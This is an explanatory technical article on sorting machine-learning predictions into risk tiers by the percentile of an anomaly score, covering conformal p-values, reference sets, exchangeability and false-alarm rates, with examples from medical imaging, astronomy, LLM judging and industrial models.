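# Sorting model predictions into risk tiers by the percentile of an anomaly score

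## What an anomaly score, a percentile and a risk tier are

A machine-learning classifier returns an answer for every input, whether or not the input resembles its training data. Developers often add an anomaly score, which measures how unlike known data the input is. The score has no natural unit, so they convert it to a percentile by ranking it against the scores of a reference set, a held-out collection of normal inputs. They then divide the percentile scale at one or two points into risk tiers, with names such as low, medium and high. The term "risk tier" is a little misleading, because a percentile measures how unusual an input is, and the prediction on an unusual input may well be right.

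One kind of classifier in clinical use names a tumour's type from DNA methylation, the pattern of chemical tags along its DNA. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) gathered 33 patient samples of tumours that were outside such a classifier's training data and that the deployed model had failed to classify accurately. For 14 of the 33, the classifier's confidence was above the clinical threshold of 0.9, so a confidence check alone would have passed them. Because the researchers chose only failures, 14 in 33 does not estimate how often unfamiliar tumours pass the threshold. An anomaly score the team built from the internal features of a sarcoma classifier did much better. Its median was 0.82 on the 27 samples from one type of laboratory array, against 0.31 on the sarcomas in that classifier's training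 data.

The same thing happens outside tumour classification. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that a very common neural network design almost always gives high confidence far from its training data. Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, note that wildlife classifiers such as SpeciesNet, which covers about 2,000 species, will assign an animal of an unknown species to one they cover. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the distribution that produced the reference data, and in-distribution if it does.

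### Kinds of anomaly score

Most anomaly scores for neural networks start from features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. Here, a higher score means a more unusual input, although some papers use the opposite sign.

The Mahalanobis score measures distance to class means. As *MahaVar* (2026) describes it, the developer averages the features of each class, estimates one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, and takes the distance from the new input's features z to the nearest class mean μ_c:

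d²(x) = minimum over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The Σ⁻¹ makes a step count for more in directions where the training data vary little.

A nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to the k-th closest training example instead of distances to means. It assumes nothing about the shape of the data, but it needs access to the individual training examples for every new input. *ReMaD* (2026) describes this as a serious burden on large datasets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) points to approximate search methods that take milliseconds over billions of images.

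To compute a density score, the developer fits a model of the data's probability density p(x) and treats inputs with low density as unusual. Such models often give OOD inputs a higher density than normal ones, a failure that *Geometry over Density* (2026) calls the "likelihood paradox". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more basic problem: the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine. However, *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that ranking by density is optimal if OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the space, though what counts as uniform depends on the choice of coordinates.

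Output scores use only the classifier's outputs. The simplest is one minus the highest class probability. Others are the entropy of the class probabilities and the energy score, which combines the raw outputs before the network turns them into probabilities. All of these measure uncertainty about which known label fits, so an ordinary photograph with two objects can get a high anomaly score.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that the best kind of anomaly score changes with the network and with how far the inputs have shifted. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compared 21 detectors on a hard benchmark built from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A Mahalanobis-type score was the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every network, but the lowest false positive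 rate that any detector reached at the usual 95% setting was 64.4%. Developers can also attach several scores to one model. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* uses four on a chest X-ray classifier, partly to catch limb X-rays uploaded by mistake. With several scores, the same image could fall in different tiers depending on which score is used.

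### From a score to a tier

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, set out the standard way to make a raw score interpretable. With tiers added at the end, it goes like this:

1. Fit the scoring function on training data, for instance by computing the class means and the covariance.
2. Apply the fitted function, unchanged, to a reference set of n normal inputs that played no part in step 1.
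3. Score the new input with the same function and find its rank among the n reference scores.
4. Compare the rank with the cutoffs and read off the tier.

Steps 1 and 2 should use separate data because a class mean sits closer, on average, to the examples used to compute it than to fresh examples from the same source. Training examples therefore get scores that are too low, and ranking against them would make ordinary inputs look unusual. Developers can carry out steps 2 to 4 on a model already in service, as long as they can find normal data that was not used to train it.

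Two formulas express the rank. Write s(x) for the score of the new input. The percentile rank is the share of reference scores below it:

r(x) = (number of reference scores below s(x)) / n

The conformal p-value counts from the other end and includes the new input in the count:

p(x) = (1 + number of reference scores at or above s(x)) / (n + 1)

Every reference score is either below s(x) or not, so the two counts add up to n, and substituting one into the other gives

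p(x) = 1 − r(x) · n/(n + 1)

The p-value is almost exactly one minus the percentile rank. The two differ by r(x)/(n + 1), which is never more than 1/(n + 1).

For example, a system might have three tiers: low up to the 95th percentile, medium from the 95th to the 99th, and high above the 99th. If the reference set has 999 scores and 12 of them are at or above a new input's score, then 987 are below it. The input's percentile rank is 987/999, or 98.8%, so it is in the medium tier. Its p-value is 13/1000 = 0.013, which is also in the medium tier because that tier covers p-values above 0.01 and up to 0.05. With 999 reference scores, the percentile rank and the p-value always give an input the same tier.

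With a small reference set, the p-value and the percentile rank can put the same input in different tiers. If there are only 50 reference scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, about 0.02, so no input can reach 0.01. But an input that scores higher than all 50 has a percentile rank of 100% and lands in the high tier. The formulas above count a tied reference score as "at or above", while *OpenBrain* (2026), a release of brain-scan labels with percentile tiers, gives ties their middle rank.

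Papers present the same percentile calculation in different forms. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses scores for which small values are unusual, so its p-value counts the reference scores at or below the new one. Anyone who combines a formula from one paper with a score from another should first check whether small or large values are unusual in each. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses a single cutoff and doesn't mention a percentile. It sorts the n nearest-neighbour distances of the reference data, sets the cutoff at the distance in position n(1 − α), and classifies anything farther out as out-of-distribution. With 1,000 distances and α = 0.05, the cutoff is the 950th distance, which is the 95th percentile.

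The 0.013 describes how rarely a normal input would look this extreme, assuming the reference inputs and new normal inputs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. It is not the probability that the input is normal or that the prediction is right.

### Three questions behind one label

A user who sees "medium risk" next to a prediction can take it to mean at least three things.

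The percentile measures how unusual an input is, but only in ways the score can detect. Li and colleagues trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network hadn't needed to learn to tell dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and most of those dogs would presumably land in the low tier. Larger networks have the same problem. For 14 ImageNet models, Li and colleagues set the threshold on output scores to accept 95% of normal images, which is the 95th percentile cutoff in the example above. On average, more than 60% of the OOD images fell on the normal side of it.

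The opposite mistake is to assume that an unusual input must be foreign. The 95th percentile is set so that about one normal input in twenty scores above it. Evidence about unusualness comes from theory about how often a cutoff flags normal inputs, and from benchmarks in which the experimenters know where each input came from.

Only labels can show whether a prediction is wrong, since somebody has to compare it with the true answer. Huo and colleagues describe a case where unusual inputs should still be accepted. A network trained on daylight photographs receives night-time infrared images of the same species. The images look very different, but the animals are known ones, so rejecting them would be a mistake. A model can be wrong just as easily on familiar inputs when they are ambiguous. Unusualness and error do overlap to some degree. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) found that a simple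 distance score ranked one image classifier's errors with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.92 for plain confidence. Benchmark experiments, field studies and labelled checks of each tier can measure how far the two overlap.

The risk tier can change with the choice of reference set. In the running example, 12 reference scores were at or above the new one. If there had been 9, the p-value would have been 0.010 and the tier high. If the developers drew another 999 normal inputs from the same source, that count would vary with a standard deviation of about 3.4, so a change of three could easily occur by chance.

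The score itself can move as well, because the class means come from a finite sample. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured this by redrawing the data behind the class means 200 times and recording T, the standard deviation of an input's score over the redraws. If the score varies roughly like a normal distribution, the chance that it crosses a cutoff t is about

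Φ(−|s(x) − t| / T)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A score one T away from the cutoff has about a 16% chance of changing sides, and a score three T away has about 0.1%. Resampling of this kind needs no labels, which is convenient, and for the same reason it has no bearing on correctness. Lee and Kang stress that a detector can be confidently wrong and perfectly stable.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

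Papers on this subject use "calibration" to mean two things. In conformal prediction, the branch of statistics that the p-value above comes from, "calibration sample" is another name for the reference set, a held-out sample that serves, in the words of *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), "only to rank these scores and choose a threshold". A developer who calls the tiers "calibrated" may mean only that they were set using such a sample.

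The other meaning concerns probabilities. A model that outputs a probability f(X) for some event Y is perfectly calibrated, by the definition in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), if

P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X)

If a model is calibrated, the event happens in 90% of the cases to which it gives 0.9. Checking this requires known outcomes, and a model that passes can still be uninformative, because one that always outputs the overall average rate is also perfectly calibrated. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) adds that the claim "the model is calibrated" is incomplete without the checks and the conditions under which the frequencies hold. Some papers need both meanings of "calibration". Gogulapati sets acceptance thresholds on 1,000 "calibration" images and separately reports a "calibration error" for the probabilities.

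Tiers can be based on the second kind of calibration. *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a system for diabetes screening, first adjusts its predicted probabilities to match the observed one-year incidence of about 6%. It then labels patients low risk below 0.035, medium risk from 0.035 up to 0.056, and high risk from 0.056. Its developers chose the cutoffs using known outcomes, so that the high tier included 72% of the validation patients who went on to develop diabetes. Among patients held back for testing, the average prediction in the high tier was 0.115 and the observed rate was 0.117, so about 12 in 100 patients labeled "high" develop diabetes within a year. In the running example, by contrast, an input is labeled "high" because fewer than 1% of the reference inputs scored as high, and nobody has yet counted the errors in that tier.

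## How published systems cut percentiles into tiers

The description of a tier system gives the score, the data used to rank inputs, and the cutoffs. Readers can use these to estimate the share of inputs that will fall in each tier, but not how many predictions in each tier are wrong. Published systems vary a lot in how thoroughly their developers have checked the tiers against known outcomes.

### OpenBrain's three tiers

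*OpenBrain*, from November 2026, is a collection of 35,838 public brain MRI scans in which a neural network has labelled the regions of each brain. Nobody has checked the labels scan by scan, so the developers give every scan a tier. They start from seven measurements, none of which needs a correct answer to compare with:

1. the share of the labelled volume that lies outside the brain
2. the number of regions with an unusual volume
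3. the share of the labelled volume in fragments far from the rest of their region
4. how much the image brightness varies within a region
5. how well the network's regions overlap with those of two other networks
6. how often the three networks disagree about individual points in the brain
7. how much the three networks differ on the volume of each region

The developers convert each measurement to a percentile by ranking it within a pool of 38,458 scans, which includes some that they later left out of the release. For overlap, where a large value is good, they use one minus the percentile. They then take the plain average of the seven percentiles r₁ to r₇:

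R(x) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₇) / 7

Finally, they sort the released scans by R. The lowest 8,960 (25%) form the HIGHCONF tier, the next 17,918 (50%) are STANDARD, and the highest 8,960 (25%) are FLAGGED. These shares don't depend on label quality, so 8,960 scans would be FLAGGED even if every label in the release were perfect. The developers describe the percentiles as "ranks, not calibrated probabilities of anatomical error".

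The developers tested R on three outside collections with reference labels. In each one they kept the quarter of scans with the lowest R and measured the Dice score, an overlap measure that equals 1 when two sets of labels match exactly. The average score rose by 1.3 percentage points on one collection, 3.7 on another and 1.5 on the third, Mindboggle-101 (from about 0.818 to 0.833, with 25 scans kept). The Mindboggle result is the most convincing because people drew those labels by hand and the developers had not used the collection to design the tiers, as they had with the other two. The reference labels in those two also follow the same software conventions as the network's training labels. R is related to label quality, but the quarter of scans it ranks best is only slightly better than average.

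These tests evaluate only the order R produces, because the developers took the lowest quarter of each outside collection instead of applying the release's tier boundaries. The released scans have no reference labels, so HIGHCONF, STANDARD and FLAGGED have no error rates.

A training experiment gives the clearest evidence of problems with high-risk scans. The developers trained the same network on 1,000 low-risk, 1,000 random or 1,000 high-risk scans, and the Dice scores on Mindboggle were 0.746, 0.710 and 0.456, respectively. Of the high-risk scans, 795 were in the FLAGGED tier. However, the developers chose the low-risk and high-risk sets using a separate image-quality score as well as R, and the sets came from different mixes of studies, so the gap can't be attributed to R alone.

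### A risk score for language-model judges

Developers often ask several language models to judge which of two answers is better, then go with the majority. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a risk score for each verdict that can be computed without knowing the correct answer. The score uses three signals: how undecided the judges are as a group, how much a judge's stated probabilities differ from what the other judges' responses predict, and how far the judges' preferences move when the answers switch order or the judging instructions change.

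The researchers use half of the items to fit a statistical model of the judges and 30% as an unlabelled reference set. They convert each signal to a percentile against that reference set, which they then freeze, and test on the remaining 20%. With z₁, z₂ and z₃ for the three percentiles, the combined risk is

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

The combined risk score gives one strong signal more weight than a plain average would. In one example, the judges unanimously reached the wrong verdict. The first two percentiles were unremarkable, at 0.652 and 0.482, but the third was almost 1 because the verdict was extremely sensitive to the test conditions. The combined risk was 0.967, compared with 0.71 for a plain average.

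Ba and colleagues then compared the scores with the correct answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the majority was wrong on 23% of all items and on 6.2% of the lower-risk half. On Chatbot Arena, where the correct answer is a human preference, the figures were 34.3% and 19.5%. The score sorts errors well on both, but a user who accepted the lower-risk half would see an error rate about three times as high on Chatbot Arena as on MMLU. The researchers warn against reading a low score as a guarantee of correctness.

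### Scores and cutoffs that use known errors

Astronomers estimate a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, from its brightness in a few colours. Duarte and Marra (2026), in *Optimizing the extraction of information from redshift probability distribution functions*, built a reliability score for these estimates. They trained a network to predict the size of the error, using galaxies for which spectroscopy gives a precise redshift. They then rank the predicted error σ against a held-out 7.5% of those galaxies:

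reliability = 1 − F(σ)

Here F(σ) is the share of held-out galaxies with a predicted error no larger than σ. A high score is good, unlike a high anomaly score. Duarte and Marra name no tiers, but a user who keeps only galaxies scoring above 0.8 will keep about 20% of any sample that resembles the reference set. They call the score a "sample-dependent percentile rank, not an absolute probability" that a redshift is correct.

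They tested it on six data sets, made by running three estimation programs on two survey depths. The rank correlation between predicted and actual error ranged from 0.50 to 0.60. One program's own uncertainty measure did far worse on the wider survey, where its correlation with actual error was close to zero overall and −0.56 for the more distant galaxies. Among those galaxies, the estimates that looked safest tended to be the worst. Converting that measure to percentiles would still have produced evenly filled tiers, but it would not have fixed the ranking, because percentiles keep the order of the original scores.

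Duarte and Marra report how unusual a galaxy is as a separate measure. They measure the distance from its colours to those of its 20th-nearest reference galaxy, and flag the galaxy if that distance is above the 99th percentile. Chemists and mapmakers use similar distance cutoffs to mark where a model applies. Duarte and Marra say that passing this check does not guarantee that an individual galaxy's redshift is correct.

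Known errors can also help choose the cutoffs, as in *DIASENTINEL*, which cuts on a predicted probability. *Two-Stage Residual Learning for Modelling Strength-Informed Optimisation of Thermal Systems* (Ansar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2026) uses models of an oil refinery and a gas turbine. One network predicts an output, such as fuel oil flow, and a second network predicts the first one's error. The size of that predicted error is the score.

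On validation data with known outputs, the researchers try every percentile from the 80th to the 95th as the cutoff for a "high" actual error, and every percentile in the same range as the cutoff for a high score. That makes 256 pairs. They keep the pair with the best F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged points that really have a high error) with recall (the share of high-error points that the score flags). They then freeze both cutoffs and count the results on test data:

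| Output | High errors among flagged points | High errors among the rest | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel oil flow | 10 of 12 | 1 of 111 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Turbine heat rate | 12 of 20 | 10 of 89 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

These are error rates for each tier, which the OpenBrain release can't provide. But the search sets the definition of a high error and the score cutoff together, so it favours whichever definition the score matches best. The definition is also relative. For fuel oil, the score cutoff is 11.92 grams per second and the average flow is 46.16 kilograms per second, so a point can be labelled "weak modelled region" for a predicted error of about 0.03% of the average flow. Ansar and colleagues note that an engineer's accepted error limit could replace the percentile.

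The same study includes a case where unusualness and predicted error don't match. The researchers searched for the best refinery settings under a range of carbon dioxide limits, allowing only settings within a set Mahalanobis distance of the known data. All eight solutions met that condition, but all got the "weak" label. The researchers have not yet rerun the refinery simulator at those settings, so it is still unclear whether the predicted errors are real.

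### What the rank is relative to

The same percentile can mean different things in two systems because their reference sets differ. *DANTE* (2026), a search for unusual signals in data from the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, initially set its cutoff at the 99th percentile of 150,000 segments that its developers had vetted as normal. OpenBrain's pool contains good and bad labels in unknown proportions, so FLAGGED means "in the worst quarter of this release" and can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate. The judge panels' reference set has the same limitation because it includes wrong verdicts.

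Some developers rank each input within its own batch instead of against a fixed reference set. Deshpande, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts*, looked for synthetic mammograms with unrealistic breast outlines. They trained the scoring function on real patients, but their most anomalous group was the top 1% of the synthetic images, so a batch of 100,000 images always has 1,000 in that group, however good the image generator is. The ranking was still informative, because human readers flagged about two thirds of the images in that group, around 1.5 to 2 times the rate in the least anomalous group.

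A batch ranking works well for deciding which images to inspect first, but it can't reveal that a whole batch has gone wrong. Suppose a faulty scanner makes all 1,000 of a day's scans look strange. A cutoff at the 95th percentile of the batch flags only 50 of them, while a cutoff from a fixed reference set could flag all 1,000. In a batch ranking, adding or removing inputs can also change the tiers of the others. OpenBrain uses both methods, computing percentiles from the larger pool and assigning tiers by sorting the release. A user could apply the R values at the tier boundaries to new scans as fixed cutoffs, but those scans would not necessarily split 25/50/25.

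#### One ranking or one per group

With a single global ranking, groups whose scores naturally run high are flagged more often. Suppose 10% of the reference scans come from one type of scanner, and 30% of those scans score above the global 95th percentile. These flagged scans make up 3% of the reference set. Only 5% of the set is above the cutoff, so the other scanners account for the remaining 2%, which is 2.2% of their scans. Ranking each group separately would flag 5% of each.

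In *OpenBrain*, scans from Philips and GE machines make up 31.1% of the FLAGGED tier but 10.1% of HIGHCONF. If the network does worse on those machines, ranking each manufacturer's scans separately would hide a real problem, but if the images merely look different, the global ranking penalises good labels. Finding out which is true requires reference labels for each group.

Separate rankings also need enough data in every group. For its count of unusual volumes, OpenBrain compares a scan with others from the same study if that study has at least 30 scans in the pool, and with the whole pool otherwise. Of the scans compared with the whole pool, 32.7% ended up in HIGHCONF, against 23.9% of the rest. The developers say the choice is "not neutral", though small studies may differ from large ones in other ways too. With a classifier, the true class of a new input is unknown, so the system has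 to use the ranking for the predicted class, which may be wrong.

Ranks from separate groups can't be compared directly. The galaxy score uses a separate reference set for each program and survey depth, so about half of the galaxies score above 0.5 in every data set. But on the wider survey, 6.1% of the redshifts from one program were badly wrong, compared with 10.8% from another, so a score of 0.5 doesn't indicate the same reliability for both programs.

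#### Ties

Ties matter when a measurement often takes the same value. If 40% of scans had no stray fragments, OpenBrain's middle-rank rule would put each of them at the 20th percentile. Counting only lower scores would put them at the 0th percentile, and counting ties as lower would put them at the 40th. Ba and colleagues count ties as lower, so an item that equals the highest reference value on one signal gets a percentile of 100%. This makes one factor in their formula zero and pushes the combined risk to practically 1, whatever the other signals are. The extra 1 in the conformal p-value avoids this by keeping the p-value above zero.

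### Combining several scores

A developer with five anomaly scores might flag any input that is above the 95th percentile on at least one of them. Each score flags 5% of normal inputs. If the scores are independent, a normal input passes all five with probability 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the rule flags

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

of normal inputs. Moving each cutoff to the 99th percentile brings the total down to 4.9%, and it can't exceed 5% however the scores are related. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni method.

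Averaging the percentiles causes a different problem, because an average of percentiles is not a percentile. Five independent percentiles are rarely all high, so their average usually stays near 50%. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) shows that the average of several p-values is not a valid p-value, but twice the average is, however the scores are related. For the geometric mean, which the judge-panel formula uses, the multiplier is e (about 2.72), or slightly less when there are only a few scores. The table gives the share of normal inputs that each rule would flag with five scores. The worst case is the relationship between the scores that produces the most flags.

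| Rule | Independent scores | Identical scores | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any percentile above 95% | 22.6% | 5% | 25% |
| Any percentile above 99% | 4.9% | 1% | 5% |
| Average percentile above 95% | under 0.001% | 5% | 10% |
| Judge-panel formula above 0.95 | 0.09% | 5% | 13.5% |

Ranking the combined score again solves this. The developer computes the combined score for every reference input, then finds the new input's place among those values. The reference values already reflect any correlation between the scores, so the developer doesn't have to model it. The sort by R does this in OpenBrain. Flagging every scan with R above 0.75 would instead have flagged about 1% of scans if the seven measurements were independent and 25% if they were identical. Ba and colleagues don't rank their combined score again. This doesn't change the order in which a person should review the verdicts,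 but a verdict with a risk of 0.95 isn't necessarily in the top 5%.

Re-ranking corrects the share of inputs in each tier but doesn't change the weight of each measurement. Three of OpenBrain's seven measurements measure disagreement between the same networks, so disagreement makes up three sevenths of R. In the developers' tests with all seven measurements, keeping the lowest-risk quarter raised the Dice score by an average of 2.17 percentage points across the three outside collections. The gain was 2.04 points when they merged the three disagreement measurements into one, and 1.51 when they dropped them. Counting disagreement three times did little harm in these tests, and disagreement clearly adds information.

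Percentiles also discard how extreme an input is. An input that scores just above the highest reference value and one that scores ten times as high both get 100%. For images, *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) instead divides each score by its own 99th percentile on held-out normal images. A value of 1 then marks the same rarity for every score. Larger values show how far a score exceeds that percentile but not how rare it is, because a value of 2 may be far less common for one score than for another. The method combines the scaled scores with a p-norm, a compromise between a sum, which dilutes one strong signal, and a maximum, which is too sensitive to a false alarm from a single score. A developer would still have to rank the combined value against those of normal images to know what share of them a cutoff would flag.

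## How often a cutoff flags normal inputs

A developer who starts the high tier at the 99th percentile expects about 1% of normal inputs to land in it. A short argument about ranks shows that this is correct on average for any model and score. But that average is over many possible reference sets, and the developer has only one. If that set is small, the true rate can easily be 2%.

### The argument from ranks

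Adding the score of one new normal input to the n reference scores gives n + 1 scores. We assume for now that no two are equal.

1. Sort all n + 1 scores from highest to lowest. If they are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 places.
2. Call its place R, counting from the top. Then R − 1 reference scores lie above it, and its conformal p-value is R/(n + 1).
3. The p-value is at most α when R is at most (n + 1)α. The number of places that qualify is ℓ = floor((n + 1)α), which is (n + 1)α rounded down to a whole number.
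4. Each place has probability 1/(n + 1), so

P(p ≤ α) = ℓ/(n + 1) ≤ α

*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) gives this proof for particle physics, where a "normal" input is a collision that known physics explains. It also shows that the inequality still holds when scores tie, because counting ties as "at or above" can only make the p-value larger.

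With 999 reference scores and α = 0.05, ℓ is 50 and the false alarm rate is exactly 5%. With 50 reference scores, (n + 1)α is 2.55, which rounds down to ℓ = 2, so the rate is 2/51, or 3.9%. Without ties, rounding lowers the rate by less than 1/(n + 1).

The plain percentile rank leaves out the extra 1 and can flag slightly too many inputs. With 50 reference scores, a new input is above the 95th percentile if at most two reference scores are at or above its own, which happens to 3 in 51 normal inputs, or 5.9%. It is above the 99th percentile if its score is higher than all 50, which happens to 1 in 51 normal inputs, about twice the intended 1%. For a fixed cutoff that matches the p-value, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* uses the reference score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. With 1,000 scores and α = 0.05, that is the 951st score, while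 the simpler rule n(1 − α) gives the 950th. The two rules flag 4.995% and 5.09% of normal inputs, so the choice hardly matters with a large reference set.

The proof uses only the rank of the score, so it holds even for a useless score. If a developer replaced the anomaly score with a random number, the 95th percentile cutoff would still flag 5% of normal inputs, but it would also flag only 5% of out-of-distribution inputs. A correct false alarm rate is therefore no evidence of a good detection rate. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that a weak score can give valid p-values but very few discoveries.

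The proof doesn't involve labels either, so a classifier could be wrong on half of the inputs in its low tier without changing the 5%. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) describes a related limitation of conformal tests, which can't reveal a mistake that a model makes about both the new inputs and the reference inputs, because the ranks look ordinary.

### When inputs are not exchangeable

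Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, but measurements taken one after another usually are not. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) address this problem in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, where a robot arm pulls blocks out of a Jenga tower. A network predicts the result of each movement, and a second set of networks estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Because each step depends on the steps before it, the researchers rank whole trajectories instead of steps. They take a high percentile of the uncertainty within each reference trajectory, then set the cutoff by ranking those values across trajectories. This guarantees that, with a chosen probability, no more than a chosen share of the steps in a new normal trajectory will exceed the cutoff.

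This makes the reference set much smaller than it looks. A hundred trajectories of a thousand steps each supply 100 reference scores, not 100,000. The same issue arises with photographs from a production line, because pictures of one batch or specimen resemble each other. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) recommends using the batch or specimen as the unit there. Seo and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only in-distribution data, and that the network's prediction can be wrong even for a step that passes.

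Developers can test exchangeability if they have later data that they know to be normal. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) does this for a particle detector at CERN, where the inputs are short stretches of data-taking. The study sets its cutoff to allow a 1% false alarm rate on clean reference stretches. The test stretches come from weeks later, so it measures the false alarm rate again on clean test data. It also reports each method's detection rate at a cutoff that flags exactly 1% of the clean test data, so that a method doesn't appear better at detecting faults just because it flags more stretches overall.

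A broader check uses all the p-values instead of one cutoff. On normal data they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Araz and Spannowsky treat any clear departure as direct evidence that exchangeability has failed. They found a severe failure in a public set of collision data. The reference events and the new events came from different mass ranges, and the classifier's score was correlated with mass, so ordinary events got p-values that were too small. Taken at face value, these p-values would have implied an excess of about 46 standard deviations, while physicists normally announce a discovery at five. Reweighting the reference events to resemble the new ones removed the false signal.

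### Why training data make a poor reference set

The proof also requires the developer to fit the score without the reference set. Otherwise the score is fitted to the n reference inputs but not to the new one, so the new input's score is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking.

This effect is most extreme with the nearest-neighbour score, because each training example is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. If a developer uses the training set's scores as the reference, they will all be zero, and any new input that isn't an exact copy of a training example will score above the 100th percentile.

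The Mahalanobis score fails more gradually. Suppose a developer computes one mean and one covariance matrix from 1,000 training examples, then uses the same examples as the reference set. If the features follow a normal distribution, standard formulas show that with 50 features, about 10% of new normal inputs land above the 95th percentile, twice the intended share. With 500 features, practically all do, because the average squared distance is about 500 for the training examples and about 1,000 for new inputs. A covariance matrix with that many entries partly fits random variation in the training sample that new inputs don't share.

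Two detectors kept to their intended false alarm rates when their cutoffs were set on separate data. *SynthSentry* (2026), a method for detecting AI-generated text in the training data of language models, estimates its mean and covariance from one pool of older text and its cutoff from another. *SynthSentry* reports that the stated false alarm rate held because of the second pool. The detector in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) is a harder case, because it trains on the same data that it screens. Its cutoff came from held-out data with no anomalies, and the measured false alarm rate matched the intended 5%.

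Choosing between models with the reference data is a less obvious form of reuse. An exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes a developer who has two finished models and keeps the one with the lower error on the reference data. The guarantee no longer holds because the choice depended on those data, even though neither model was trained on them. The same applies to a developer who tries several anomaly scores on the reference set and keeps the one with the most convenient cutoff. Using a third set of normal data only for choosing avoids this problem.

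Some software breaks the condition even when the developer uses it correctly. Hennhöfer and colleagues list five detectors in PyOD, a popular Python library, whose scoring functions do not stay fixed after training. P-values from these detectors are invalid even with a separate reference set.

#### Getting more from scarce data

Setting normal data aside leaves less for fitting the score, which is a problem when there is little of it. The proof requires only that the new input and the reference inputs be treated equally, and a separate reference set is the simplest way to do that. Full conformal prediction is another way, and it sets no data aside. The developer adds the new input to the data, fits the score on all n + 1 inputs, and then ranks them. The guarantee is exact because the fit adapts to every input equally. However, the developer must refit the score for every new input, which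 is rarely practical for a large neural network.

Cross-validation is a compromise in which the developer splits the normal data into, say, ten parts. The developer fits the score on nine parts, applies it to the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been left out once. Each normal input then has a score from a fit that did not use it, so all the scores can serve as reference scores. Hennhöfer and colleagues offer several versions in their software, but caution that the guarantees differ between versions and are not equivalent to the exact guarantee for separate data.

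### The rate for one particular reference set

The 5% in the proof is an average over new inputs and over reference sets. Bates and colleagues explain why this may not satisfy a company with one expensive set of clean data. The company sets its cutoffs once, and from then on a fixed share of normal inputs will exceed them. If that share is 7%, scoring more inputs will not bring it down to 5%.

The possible values of this share follow a known distribution. Bates and colleagues take the result from earlier work by Vladimir Vovk, one of the founders of conformal prediction. If the reference inputs are independent draws and the scores have no ties,

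false alarm rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), with ℓ = floor((n + 1)α)

To see why, replace each reference score by the share of all normal inputs that score higher. These shares are n independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rule p ≤ α flags every input that scores above the ℓ-th highest reference score, so the false alarm rate is the ℓ-th smallest of the n random numbers. That quantity has a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Its mean is ℓ/(n + 1), in agreement with the proof. When (n + 1)α is a whole number, its standard deviation is

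√(α(1 − α)/(n + 2))

With a cutoff at the 95th percentile, the share of normal inputs flagged has a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points if the cutoff is set from 100 reference inputs, and 0.7 points if it is set from 1,000. With 100 inputs, the true rate could therefore easily be 3% or 7% instead of 5%.

The false alarm rates of higher cutoffs vary more relative to the intended rate. At the 99th percentile with 100 reference inputs, ℓ is 1 and the cutoff is the highest reference score. There is a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance that none of the 100 reference inputs came from the most unusual 2% of normal inputs, in which case the actual false alarm rate is above 2%. Even with 999 reference scores, as in the running example, 95% of reference sets give a share of normal inputs above the 95th percentile between about 3.7% and 6.4%, and a share in the high tier between about 0.5%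 and 1.7%.

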